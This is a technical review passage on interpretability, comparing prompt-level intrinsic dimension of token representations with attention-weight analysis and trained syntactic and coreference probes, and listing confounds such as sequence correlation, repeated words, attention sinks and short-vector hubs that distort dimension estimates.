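### What intrinsic dimension would detect

None of these studies estimated the ID of the token cloud. Hosseini and colleagues came closest, computing the participation ratio of seven-token stretches from walks on a 36-word grid. This linear measure can be at most six for seven points. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 27B, it was about 1.4 standard deviations lower late in the prompt than near the beginning. The model also predicted the later stretches better, so predictability could explain the drop as easily as learned relations could.

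If the points in a token cloud differed only in their position on the graph and filled it continuously, the cloud's ID would be one for a ring and two for a square grid. ID could then distinguish a ring from a grid, but it could not show how the words are arranged on the grid. There are roughly 2.6 trillion ways to arrange 16 words on a four-by-four grid, not counting rotations and reflections, and all of them would have an ID of two.

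A real prompt probably wouldn't give these values, because its words repeat so often. The grid has 24 links, which the walk can cross in either direction, so each of the 48 possible steps occurs about 29 times in 1,400 tokens. Arditi found that occurrences of the same word form separate clusters depending on which word came before. At the range scaling of 4 that Viswanathan and colleagues use, the nearest neighbours of "math" after "plane" would therefore mostly be other occurrences of "math" after "plane". The estimate would measure small differences between these repeats, not the grid.

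Averaging each word's vectors would remove the repeats but leave only 16 points. The estimators also assume random spacing, which a regular arrangement violates. On an evenly spaced ring, every word's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so TwoNN gives an infinite dimension. Comparing the distances to the second and fourth neighbours instead gives about 1.2.

The task could still provide a good test of the weak reading, because researchers can change the relations while controlling vocabulary and predictability. For example, one graph could place the words on a grid that wraps around at its edges, giving each word four neighbours, and another could link each of the same words to four others at random. All the words would be equally common in long walks on either graph, and a model that had fully learned the links would have the same average surprisal on both, log 4 or 1.39 nats. If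 the token clouds differed in ID at equal measured surprisal, neither predictability nor word frequency could easily explain the difference.

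## Attention weights and trained probes as evidence of token relations

The grid experiments used invented relations. For ordinary text, researchers have two established ways to look for relations between particular tokens. They can read the attention weights that a model computes for every pair of tokens, or they can train a probe to predict a relation from the token representations.

### One sentence, three kinds of result

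In "Anna dropped the glass and it broke", the pronoun "it" refers to "glass". The table shows each method's output for this sentence. The attention figures are for BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They exclude the marker tokens that BERT adds. The probes and the intrinsic dimension (ID) use one layer.

| Method | What it returns | Number of values | Result for "it" and "glass" |
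|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | A weight for each ordered pair of tokens in each head | 7,056 | Two weights per head, one in each direction |
| Structural probe | A predicted grammatical distance for each pair | 21 | A distance, ideally 3 |
| Coreference probe | A predicted label for each pair | 21 | Same referent or not |
| Prompt-level ID | The dimension of the token cloud | 1 | None |

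The structural probe predicts how many steps separate two words in the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The path from "it" goes to its verb "broke", then to the first verb "dropped", and then to the object "glass", which makes three steps. "Anna" is also three steps from "it", so even a perfect structural probe can't show which noun the pronoun refers to. Showing that requires a probe trained on pronouns and their referents, because a probe learns to detect only the kind of relation in its training labels.

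The entry for ID is only for comparison, since seven tokens are too few for an estimate.

### Attention heads that follow grammar and reference

An attention head turns each token representation into a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ),

and the head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. Suppose that, in one head, the inner product of the query of "it" with the keys is 3 for "glass", 1 for "Anna" and 0 for the other five tokens. The weights are then 0.72 for "glass", 0.10 for "Anna" and 0.04 for each of the others. Equal weights would be 0.14. The weight from "glass" to "it" uses a different query and key, so it can be completely different.

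In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether attention weights follow known relations. Without any training, they took the word that received the most weight from each head in BERT-base as that head's prediction. They compared these predictions with dependency labels for newspaper text and with a baseline that always picks the word a fixed number of positions away.

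| Relation | Best head | Best fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun ("the" to "glass") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to verb ("glass" to "dropped") | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive to noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Subject to verb ("it" to "broke") | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifier to noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some attention heads clearly specialise in one relation, but no single head does well at syntax as a whole. The baseline also matters, since 70% accuracy on noun modifiers is no better than picking the next word.

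For coreference, Clark and colleagues measured how often an attention head, processing a word that refers back to something, gave the most weight to one of that word's antecedents. The best head, with no training on coreference, was right for 64% of pronouns, close to the 70% achieved by simple hand-written rules that matched words, number, gender and person. Choosing the nearest other mention was right for 29%. Some word always receives the most weight, so the test does not show how to recognise words that have no antecedent.

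Combining all the attention heads recovers more syntax. Clark and colleagues trained a probe that received only the attention weights between two words and predicted whether one depended on the other. It identified the correct head word 61% of the time, or 77% when it also received word vectors that don't depend on context. A probe given those vectors and the distances between words, but no attention weights, reached 58%. The same probe on a BERT with mostly random weights reached 30%, so the information comes from what BERT learned in training.

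### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Researchers also dispute whether the weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. They found very different sets of weights that gave equivalent predictions.

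Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how explanation is defined, and that a test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests for recurrent networks, an older type of model that processes text one word at a time. One test replaced the learned weights with uniform ones, and another trained a complete model to use different weights. They found alternative weights, but these performed poorly in a simple diagnostic test. They concluded that the earlier results do not rule out attention as a useful explanation.

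*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that "explanation" in this dispute meant only identifying the input tokens that matter most for a prediction. It recommends using input saliency methods instead of attention, because they are designed for this purpose and assign each input token an importance score.

An attention head can reliably follow a relation between two tokens without being important for the prediction. If several heads link "it" to "glass", for example, changing the weights in one of them may hardly affect the output. Clark and colleagues similarly say that they wanted to find out what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. The objections by Jain and Wallace therefore undermine the assumption that a large weight means the model relies on that link, but not the accuracies for syntax and coreference.

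The weight also leaves out how much information passes between the tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring the length of the vector that a head actually adds,

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖,

where f(xⱼ) is token j's representation after the head has transformed it. Suppose "it" gives a weight of 0.6 to "and" and 0.2 to "glass". If the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 5, "and" contributes a vector of length 0.3 and "glass" one of length 1.0, which reverses the order. This correction matters in BERT, where over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a separator token, and changing that attention barely affects the output. But the length measures only how much a token contributes, not whether later layers use it.

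### Why a head attends to a particular token

Newer work tries to explain the weights themselves. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes before the softmax:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k.

Here x_q and x_k are the representations of the token that attends and the token that receives attention, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Sparse autoencoders approximate each representation as a sum of learned directions, called features. If feature m has strength aₘ and direction vₘ in the first token, and feature n has strength bₙ and direction uₙ in the second, the pair contributes aₘ bₙ vₘᵀ W uₙ to the score. The full score is the sum of these contributions, plus terms for biases and for the autoencoders' reconstruction errors.

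Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", which the model continued with "Sally". The heads responsible attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for aunt and uncle names from "Sally", only in the attention calculation of these heads, the model predicted other, generic names for an aunt. The experiment identifies two tokens, the property that links them, and an effect on the output.

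The explanation is incomplete, though, because the final weight depends on the scores of all the tokens. It may be equally important to know why a head did not attend to other tokens. The method decomposes those scores too, but the researchers still have to search them by hand for important inhibition. Each score can also have many terms. With 50 active features in each token, it is the sum of 2,500 interactions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) mostly simplifies this to rules with one feature per token, and leaves cases that depend on a balance of positive and negative interactions to future work.

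A large weight may also have little to do with the token that attends. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) isolates the part of the score that is the same for every query and reflects how strongly a token attracts a head's attention in general. If "glass" receives a large weight from every word in the sentence, a large weight from "it" is poor evidence of a link between the two. Comparing that weight with the weights "glass" receives from the other words is a useful check.

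Several studies find that only a few directions determine whether a head attends from one token to another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the space of queries and keys into low-dimensional parts and identifies some for semantic categories and others for binding, which connects items that belong together. Attention scores are high when a query and a key align within these parts. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for low-dimensional features that earlier components of a model write into tokens and that cause a head to attend to those tokens.

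### The structural probe

Probes look for relations in the token representations instead of the weights. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between word vectors could match distances in the dependency tree. They did not expect this of the full vectors, which contain much besides syntax, so the probe first applies a learned matrix B:

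d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Here hᵢ is the representation of word i, averaged over its tokens if it has several, and d_T(i, j) is the number of steps between words i and j in the tree. Training fits a single B for all sentences by minimising the average of |d_T(i, j) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)²| over all pairs of words in the training sentences. To recover the tree of a new sentence, a program computes the distances between all its words and finds their minimum spanning tree.

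*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that explains the method, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence but four steps apart in the tree, while "chef" and "was" are one step apart in the tree. In the article's illustration, the distances between word vectors reflect the tree only after B is applied.

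Squaring the distance makes an exact match possible. The root of the tree, "dropped" in the example, sits at the origin, and each link has its own perpendicular direction of length one. Each word then lies at the sum of the directions on its path from the root. The difference between two words contains only the directions on the path between them, so its squared length equals the number of links. For "it" and "glass" this gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A sentence of n words has n − 1 links and needs that many directions for an exact match, so the seven-word example needs six.

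Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on newspaper sentences with BERT and with ELMo, an older recurrent language model.

| Representation | Share of tree links recovered |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| ELMo's starting vectors after an untrained layer | 59.8% |
| Linking each word to the next, with no probe | 48.9% |
| ELMo's starting vectors alone | 26.8% |

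The untrained layer mixes in information from the context but has learned nothing about language. The gap of about 20 points between it and the trained models is therefore the best evidence that training put syntactic structure into the representations.

The structure also takes up few directions, since letting B map to more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve accuracy, although BERT-large uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. This fits the calculation above, because 64 dimensions are enough in principle for any sentence of up to 65 words. These figures are compatible with a prompt-level ID of around ten, because the rank of B, like the PCA dimension, counts linear directions, and a single B has to work for all sentences.

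*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) reports that a parser as simple as the structural probe recovered more links from the same representations in seven of nine languages. So the number of links recovered depends on the probe as well as the model. Hewitt and Manning had expected more complex probes to be more accurate, and designed theirs to test a stricter claim, that the distances encode the whole tree.

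### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. A control task has the same inputs as the real task but random labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure for parts of speech. Each distinct word receives a random label, such as "verb" for "glass", and keeps it wherever it occurs. A new probe then learns these labels. Its accuracy indicates how well such a probe can memorise words, and

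selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe reaches 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the control, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorising words could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found that for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. For dependency links, they found that the neural networks were more accurate and could be made more selective with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

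*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason for caution. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech and was the least selective of the probes compared by the selectivity measure, but a different test showed the opposite. The control task assumes that the representations contain no information about the random labels. But each label depends only on the word, so any representation that identifies the word helps a probe learn the label, and success on the control task is not entirely due to the probe.

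A control should also test for the most likely shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning recovers the answer. Inserting earlier states recovers it more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC (the chance that a probe scores a random success above a random failure), by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

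For relations between tokens, the likely shortcut is the distance between two words in the text. Random labels for individual words do not test for this shortcut. An equivalent control for relations would shuffle the labels among pairs that are the same number of words apart.

### Type and direction of a relation

The structural probe can show that "dropped" and "glass" are linked, but not that one is the object of the other. Distances are the same in both directions, so the probe also cannot distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat". To solve this problem, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) added angles in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. Their polar probe also learns a matrix B. It is trained to make squared distances match the tree, as before, and to make the difference vectors B(hᵢ − hⱼ) parallel for links of the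 same type and perpendicular for links of different types.

The probe classifies a link by comparing the link's difference vector with the average vector of each type and choosing the type with the largest absolute cosine. Swapping the two words in the subtraction reverses the difference vector and the sign of the cosine, so the sign indicates which word depends on the other.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested whether links of the same type pointed in more similar directions than links of different types. The AUROC was 95% for the polar probe, 74% for the structural probe, 80% for the original vectors without a probe, and 50% for a polar probe trained on a model with random weights. They suggest that the original vectors reached 80% because words of the same class lie close together, so the difference between a determiner and a noun points in a similar direction whether or not the two belong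 together. The test used only pairs known to be linked, so word class could also account for part of the polar probe's 95%.

A stricter score requires the probe to find the link, its type and its direction. On this score the polar probe reached 70.2% in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama 2 7B and 60.6% in Mistral 7B. In Llama 2, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, the probe worked best with 128.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) then tested both probes on 80,000 artificial sentences. Accuracy fell by 0.4 on a scale from zero to one when adverbs placed a subject and its verb three words apart, as in "the cat quickly and silently walks". In sentences such as "the mouse by the cat moves", the noun next to the verb often caused errors. In ordinary text, the probes recovered far more links overall than distances between the original vectors did,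 but they were no better for the most deeply nested links.

Surprisal had little effect on the probes' accuracy, whereas prompt-level ID correlates with average surprisal. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the first is about the accuracy of a prediction and the second is about the size of a measurement. Even so, a probe's output for a pair of words is less likely than ID to reflect only how predictable the words are. The more serious risk for probes is that they label words as related just because the words are close together.

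### From decoding a relation to using it

A successful probe shows that a relation can be decoded from the representations, but the model may not use it. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that a probe shows only whether a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested whether the accuracy of syntax probes predicts a model's grammatical behaviour. It trained three kinds of probe on 32 open-weight models and tested the same models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains a small error. Models with more accurate probes were not clearly better at preferring the grammatical sentence, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to a model's grammatical ability. The models may still use the syntactic structure, because the probes may miss the part of it that BLiMP tests.

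Interventions provide better evidence that a model uses a relation. A researcher changes the suspected relation inside the model and checks whether the output changes as expected. Kamath and colleagues did this with the question of whether a banana is yellow. They found two groups of attention heads that compare the stated colour with "banana", one active when the two fit and the other when they do not. At the colour token, they weakened a feature for yellow and strengthened one for red, but only in the calculation of these heads' queries. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed from yes to no.

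A similar experiment for "it" and "glass" could take the features of "glass" that attract the pronoun's attention and transfer them to "Anna". If the model then continued the text as though Anna had broken, it would be using the link. The change would have to stay inside the relevant heads, as in the banana experiment, because altering the whole representation of "glass" could affect much more than the link.

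An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. In the Aunt Sally example, the researchers had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when some heads stop attending to a token. Changing fewer than half as many heads was enough when they held the attention of all other heads fixed. So if changing one head had no effect, that would not show that the model ignores the relation.

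### Exchanging the labels

The results for attention and probes depend on which token has which vector, but the ID does not. For any reordering π of the n tokens in a cloud,

ID(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) = ID(x₁, …, xₙ).

Suppose a coreference probe links "it" to "glass". If "glass" and "Anna" exchange vectors, the probe links "it" to "Anna", but the ID stays the same. The participation ratio, the length of the minimum spanning tree and any other quantity that depends only on the positions of the points also stay the same.

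ID may still be statistically linked to certain relations across many prompts, since a real model might never produce the exchanged cloud. But one number contains too little information to identify the relations in a particular text. Seven words can form 16,807 different trees, while an ID between 5 and 20, measured to within 3%, has only about 24 distinguishable values. Measuring ID at several layers would help somewhat, though neighbouring layers tend to give similar values.

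A relation can also have very little effect on the distances that ID estimators use. If token vectors had 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance, and a relation made two tokens identical in 128 of them, the tokens' expected squared distance would fall by 128/4,096, or 3%, and their distance by only 1.6%. In a cloud with an ID of ten, bringing a token's second neighbour 1.6% closer would move it ahead of the first in about 15% of cases. A probe that had learned the right 128 directions would map the two tokens to the same point, even though their full distance would hardly stand out. Real vectors vary much more along some directions than others, so the effect on the full distance could be larger or smaller.

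### What a measure without labels can add

ID has practical advantages over a probe. It needs no labelled sentences or training, so it can't memorise words or learn the task. It can also respond to dependence that no annotation scheme covers, such as a consistent tone or the layout of a table. Diego-Simón and colleagues list the need for a known structure as a limitation of their polar probe and suggest that an unsupervised probe could help discover unexpected structures. ID could help find texts or layers where such a structure might exist, but a change in ID would not identify it. Attention weights can also be computed without labels, and they keep information about pairs of tokens.

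The studies that combine ID with trained readouts do not compare the two on token relations. Cheng and colleagues probed for properties of whole sequences, and Viswanathan and colleagues compared prompt-level ID with the tuned lens, which predicts the next token rather than a relation.

No known published study has compared prompt-level ID with relation probes or relation-specific attention heads on the same prompts. One direct experiment would be to switch off the heads that follow coreference and measure the ID of the token cloud in later layers. The control would be to switch off the same number of other heads in the same layers. If switching off the coreference heads changed the ID more than the control did, with similar effects on surprisal, the ID would depend at least partly on the mechanism that links pronouns to their referents. The ID would still not identify which pronouns and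 referents are linked, because the researchers would have used attention to find those pairs.

*Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) proposes estimating k, the approximate number of independent ways in which token representations vary, once for a whole domain of text, and giving a model about k attention heads. Each head can track one pattern of relations between tokens, so a layer with more heads can track more patterns at once. The paper predicts that a model with about k heads should be nearly as accurate as one with far more, because the extra heads should be redundant. It presents this reasoning as an analogy rather than a derivation, since a head does not correspond to a single dimension and deeper layers work with transformed representations. Even if the prediction holds, it would concern how many patterns of attention are useful in that domain, not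 which tokens any head connects.

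## What else changes the dimension of a token cloud

Besides predictability and genre, several properties of the token sequence and of its vectors can change a prompt's ID without changing any semantic relation. Researchers cannot check prompt-level ID against labelled pairs of tokens, so a study that links it to meaning has to rule out these other causes one by one.

### Tokens that are close in the sequence

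Successive tokens share context, so they are not the independent samples that nearest-neighbour estimators assume. Measurements over time, such as temperature readings taken every second, have the same problem. Theiler described it in 1986, and his thesis, *Quantifying Chaos*, gives the full argument for the correlation dimension, which Du and Tanaka-Ishii applied to a model's predictions.

Take N points in m dimensions. Each coordinate is random noise, but successive values have a correlation of a. Two successive points are then closer together than two unrelated points, by a factor of √(1 − a) on average. At small distances, a successive pair is therefore (1 − a)^(−m/2) times as likely as an unrelated pair to lie within a given distance. Successive pairs make up only 2/N of all pairs, but they outnumber the rest at small distances when

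N < 2(1 − a)^(−m/2).

With too few points, there is a range of cutoff distances that include nearly all the successive pairs and hardly any others. The share of pairs stays flat at 2/N over this range, which looks like a dimension near zero. With a = 0.9 and m = 20, avoiding this takes far more than 20 billion points.

Theiler's remedy is to leave out all pairs that are fewer than W steps apart in time. In a simulation of noise with 10,000 points and a correlation of 0.9, the standard method gave slopes that seemed to level off as m increased, as if the noise had a low dimension. With W = 10, the slopes kept rising with m, as they should. For a deterministic system with a known dimension of about 7.5, the estimates converged to that value with W = 10 but did not converge without the exclusion.

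For a ten-dimensional token cloud, the formula requires more than 64 tokens if the correlation between successive tokens is 0.5, more than 6,250 if it is 0.8, and more than 200,000 if it is 0.9. A prompt of 1,024 tokens is long enough only in the first case. Successive tokens are usually different words, so their correlation may well be lower than in a smooth physical signal, but it would have to be measured at each layer.

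The effect on nearest-neighbour estimates depends on the neighbourhood scale. Suppose that token representations follow a random walk, so that the squared distance between two tokens grows in proportion to how many positions apart they are. If a token's four nearest neighbours are the two tokens before it and the two after it, its fourth neighbour is √2 times as far away as its second. A range scaling of 4 then gives a dimension of about 2.4, however many dimensions the walk has. If a tenth of the tokens in a ten-dimensional cloud had such neighbours, the average log ratio would imply a dimension of about 7.6. TwoNN would instead overestimate the dimension, because the tokens just before and just after are about equally far away, and a distance ratio near one implies a high dimension.

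If successive tokens are more alike in ordinary text than in shuffled text, a range scaling of 4 could give ordinary text a lower ID for that reason alone. But in the shuffling experiments, shuffling also raised the ID estimated with TwoNN, which would have given ordinary text a higher ID if its tokens were close to both adjacent tokens. Sequence order is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, unless most tokens were close to only one of their two neighbours in the sequence.

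Neither Viswanathan and colleagues nor Vallisa and colleagues describe excluding neighbours that are close in the sequence. With W = 10, this would remove only 18 of the 1,023 possible neighbours of each token in the middle of a 1,024-token prompt. In *Estimating the Fractal Dimension of Chaotic Time Series* (1990), Theiler mentions sampling less often as an alternative, but this reduces the amount of data. Keeping every tenth token of the prompt would leave about 100.

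In text, the exclusion also removes some of the relations that the ID is supposed to reflect, because many grammatical links join neighbouring words, such as "the" and "glass". And if a subject runs through the entire prompt, all the tokens may be correlated, in which case no window is wide enough. *Quantifying Chaos* reports that some systems have correlations as long as the recording.

Theiler also recommends comparing the data with artificial series that have the same frequency spectrum. To make one, a program splits the series into waves, gives each wave a random starting point and adds them back together. This preserves the correlation between values at every time lag but destroys any other structure. For a prompt, the series would be the token vectors in order. If the artificial vectors had the same ID as the real ones, correlation along the sequence would be enough to explain that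 ID.

### Position in the text

Token representations can also contain information about a token's position in the prompt, even in models that do not add position vectors to the input embeddings. Causal attention can produce this information because later tokens attend to more text than earlier ones.

Consider an attention head that gives equal weight to all the tokens so far. At token t it adds the average of t vectors. One token later, that average has moved by only about 1/t of the length of a typical vector, if the vectors are independent. By token 500 the step is 0.2% of that length. For two averages that are k tokens apart, the squared distance is proportional to

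1/t − 1/(t + k) = k / [t(t + k)].

When k is small compared with t, this grows in proportion to k, as in a random walk. The head therefore adds a smooth path to the token cloud even if the prompt is a random list of words. If the path accounts for much of the distance between tokens, each token's nearest neighbours will be the tokens closest to it in the text.

Researchers can remove the part of the representation that depends only on position by averaging the vectors at each position over many prompts and subtracting that average from each prompt's vector at that position. This does not remove the running average, which differs between texts.

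A fixed positional part is a weak explanation for differences between prompts of equal length, since all of them contain it. It is also unlikely to explain the differences between word classes, because determiners and nouns both occur throughout a document. It can still affect the absolute ID and how the ID changes from layer to layer.

### Repeated words

At the embedding layer of models with rotary embeddings, all copies of a token have the same vector. If a token has exactly one other copy in the prompt, the distance to its nearest neighbour is zero, so the ratio of its second-nearest-neighbour distance to its nearest-neighbour distance is infinite. If it has two or more other copies, both distances are zero and the ratio is undefined. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026), a study of embedding tables, leaves such points out. Viswanathan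 and colleagues plot the ID from the embedding layer onwards but do not describe how they treat identical copies there.

After a few layers the copies of a repeated word have moved apart, so every ratio is finite, but a few large ratios can still distort the estimate. Take a prompt of 1,024 tokens with a TwoNN dimension of 10, so the log ratios average 0.1. Suppose that 25 words occur exactly twice, and that each copy is ten times closer to the other copy than to the next nearest token. Each of these 50 tokens then has a log ratio of 2.3. The sum of the log ratios rises from 102 to 213, and the estimated dimension falls from 10 to 4.8, although only 5% of the tokens are repeated. Dropping the largest tenth of the ratios, as Facco and colleagues do, would remove all 50.

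Words that occur three or four times distort the estimate at a range scaling of 4, which compares the distances to the second and fourth neighbours. The second neighbour of such a word is a copy and the fourth is not, so the ratio of the distances is very large. Using both scales is a partial check, because different words affect each one.

Very common words can instead raise the ID, because the ratios around them mostly measure how copies of one word differ. If the copies of "the" vary in 30 independent ways, they raise the estimate for a ten-dimensional cloud. Repetition can therefore raise or lower the ID, depending on how often each word occurs and how far context separates its copies.

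Time series data have a similar problem because instruments round their readings, so some points coincide. Theiler describes a remedy that adds noise as large as the rounding step, but this would work badly for token vectors. Noise in 4,096 coordinates has a very high dimension, and the distances between copies would be entirely noise. A better test would be to ignore other copies of the same word when searching for neighbours. If the difference between ordinary and shuffled prompts remained, the spread of copies could not explain it.

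### Attention sinks and stretched directions

In many language models, the first token receives a large share of the attention, whatever word it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A few coordinates of its vector are often far larger than those in other tokens' vectors, which makes the vector unusually long.

A single sink token can dominate any measure based on variance. Suppose a prompt has one sink and 1,023 other tokens. The other tokens have an ID of ten but lie on a surface that curves through 100 directions, with a variance of one along each, so their typical length is ten. The sink lies in a direction outside those 100.

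| Measure | No sink | Sink 32 times as long as other tokens | Sink 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 100 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Directions for 90% of the variance | 90 | 81 | 1 |
| TwoNN | 10 | 10.01 | 10.01 |

TwoNN barely changes because the sink contributes only one ratio out of 1,024 and is never among another token's nearest neighbours. Some studies use *prompt entropy*, the entropy of the shares of the total squared length along different directions. A long sink makes these shares less even, which lowers the entropy too.

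If a sink forms in the early layers and disappears near the end, linear measures of dimension fall and then recover, a pattern called a compression valley. The ID of the remaining tokens may rise in the same layers without contradicting this. Recomputing the linear measures without the first token would show how much of the valley that token causes.

A sink token would affect the correlator that Song and colleagues convert into a dimension in yet another way. If the sink is 32 times as long as the other tokens and perpendicular to them, it doubles the correlator's denominator, the average squared length, but hardly changes the average inner product. This halves the correlator, so the formula gives about twice the dimension, while the participation ratio falls by 96%.

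A coordinate that varies widely across all the tokens also affects nearest neighbours. Token vectors are often *anisotropic*: a few directions carry most of the variance. For example, 1,024 tokens might be spread evenly over a range of 100 in each of three directions, with a standard deviation of one in each of five others. This cloud has eight dimensions, but neighbouring tokens are about ten apart along the wide directions and only about three apart along the narrow ones combined, so the estimate will be closer to three than to eight.

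A layer could therefore change the estimated ID just by stretching some directions. If the stretch is reversible, a linear probe can still extract the same relations, because its learned matrix can undo the stretch.

### Short vectors as hubs

Unusually short vectors can distort a nearest-neighbour estimate much more severely. In high dimensions, points near the centre of a cloud often become *hubs*, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others.

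Quemy found this in the embedding tables of language models, which hold one starting vector, or row, for every token in the vocabulary. Two long vectors of equal length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart. A very short vector lies near the origin, so it is only about one length from each of them. If a table has several hundred short rows, the two nearest neighbours of a long row are likely to be short rows at almost the same distance. If those distances are 1.000 and 1.002, the log of their ratio is 0.002, which implies a dimension of 500.

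Kataiwa and colleagues found that the dimension of Pythia's table grows with model size. Quemy reproduced those values using the Levina–Bickel estimator with five neighbours, then removed the shortest tenth of the rows.

| Model | Full table | Shortest tenth removed | All rows scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Pythia 12B | 122 | 17 | 17 |
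| Gemma 4 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 754 | 74 | 34 |

Removing the short rows lowered the estimated dimension by at least 40% in eight of eleven models, and most of the growth with model size disappeared. Removing a random tenth of the rows instead raised the estimate slightly, so the fall is not just a result of having fewer points. Putting back a random quarter of the short rows raised the estimate for Pythia 160M from 10 to 26, almost its original value. Gemma 4 is a useful negative control because all its rows have the same length, and its estimate did not change.

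Scaling all rows to length one can distort the dimension estimate. GLM-4.7 has 485 rows of almost zero length that point in the same direction, and scaling turns them into nearly a single point. After scaling, the model's Levina–Bickel estimate rose from 71 to 90, while its TwoNN estimate fell from 40 to 15. Quemy states that the merged rows lower the estimate, but this matches only the TwoNN result. The Levina–Bickel rise makes sense because five neighbours at almost the same distance give ratios close to one, which produce a high estimate.

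Sample size also affected the estimate. TwoNN estimated a dimension of 14 for the full table of Pythia 160M, but a median of 161 for random samples of 1,000 rows, about the number of tokens in the prompts that Viswanathan and colleagues used. In a small sample, a long row is further from the other long rows, so its nearest neighbours are more often short ones.

These results do not apply directly to prompts. In Pythia the short rows mostly belong to rare tokens, which ordinary text seldom contains, but in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the shortest rows belong to frequent tokens. Quemy measured only the starting vectors and left tracking these tokens through the layers to future work.

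A hub in a token cloud could also lower the estimate. In an extreme case where all token vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, adding one token near the origin gives each of the others a distance ratio of about 1.41, so the cloud's TwoNN dimension is about 2.9. Adding two such tokens instead brings the ratios close to one and makes the dimension very large. Researchers could check for hubs by recomputing the prompt-level ID without the tenth of tokens that have the shortest vectors. They should do this separately for ordinary and shuffled prompts, because shuffling may change the vectors' lengths.

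Hubs also complicate the link between local dimension and meaning. Lee and colleagues found that tokens with a low dimension in the embedding table often have neighbours with related meanings. Quemy estimated the dimension around each GPT-2 token from 20 neighbours and found values above 300 for 54% of the longest quarter of token vectors, but for only 4% of the shortest quarter. Removing the short vectors left no token above 300. A high value estimated from 20 neighbours therefore often reflects the length of a token's vector rather than the lack of a coherent group around it. Lee and colleagues used 1,200 neighbours, which makes a hub of a few hundred vectors less influential, but repeating their comparison without the short vectors would show whether hubs affect their result.

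### Whether the vectors lie on a manifold

Estimating a single dimension makes most sense if the points lie on or near a manifold, a shape that looks like flat space of the same dimension around every point. The surface of a ball is a manifold of dimension two. If a wire is attached to it, the combined shape is no longer a manifold, because it has dimension two on the surface, dimension one on the wire and no single dimension where they meet.

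Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested this assumption on GPT-2's embedding table in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025). According to Quemy, their method estimates a dimension at each token from how the number of neighbours grows with the radius. On a manifold, this dimension should be the same everywhere. At small radii, they found a median of 389, with the middle half of the tokens ranging from 2 to 531. They interpreted this spread as a violation of the manifold hypothesis.

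Quemy ran their published test on 4,000 tokens before and after removing the shortest tenth of the rows.

| Result | Full table | Shortest tenth removed |
|---|---|---|
| Median dimension, small radius | 507 | 41 |
| Share of tokens above 300, small radius | 82% | 0% |
| Median dimension, large radius | 46 | 57 |
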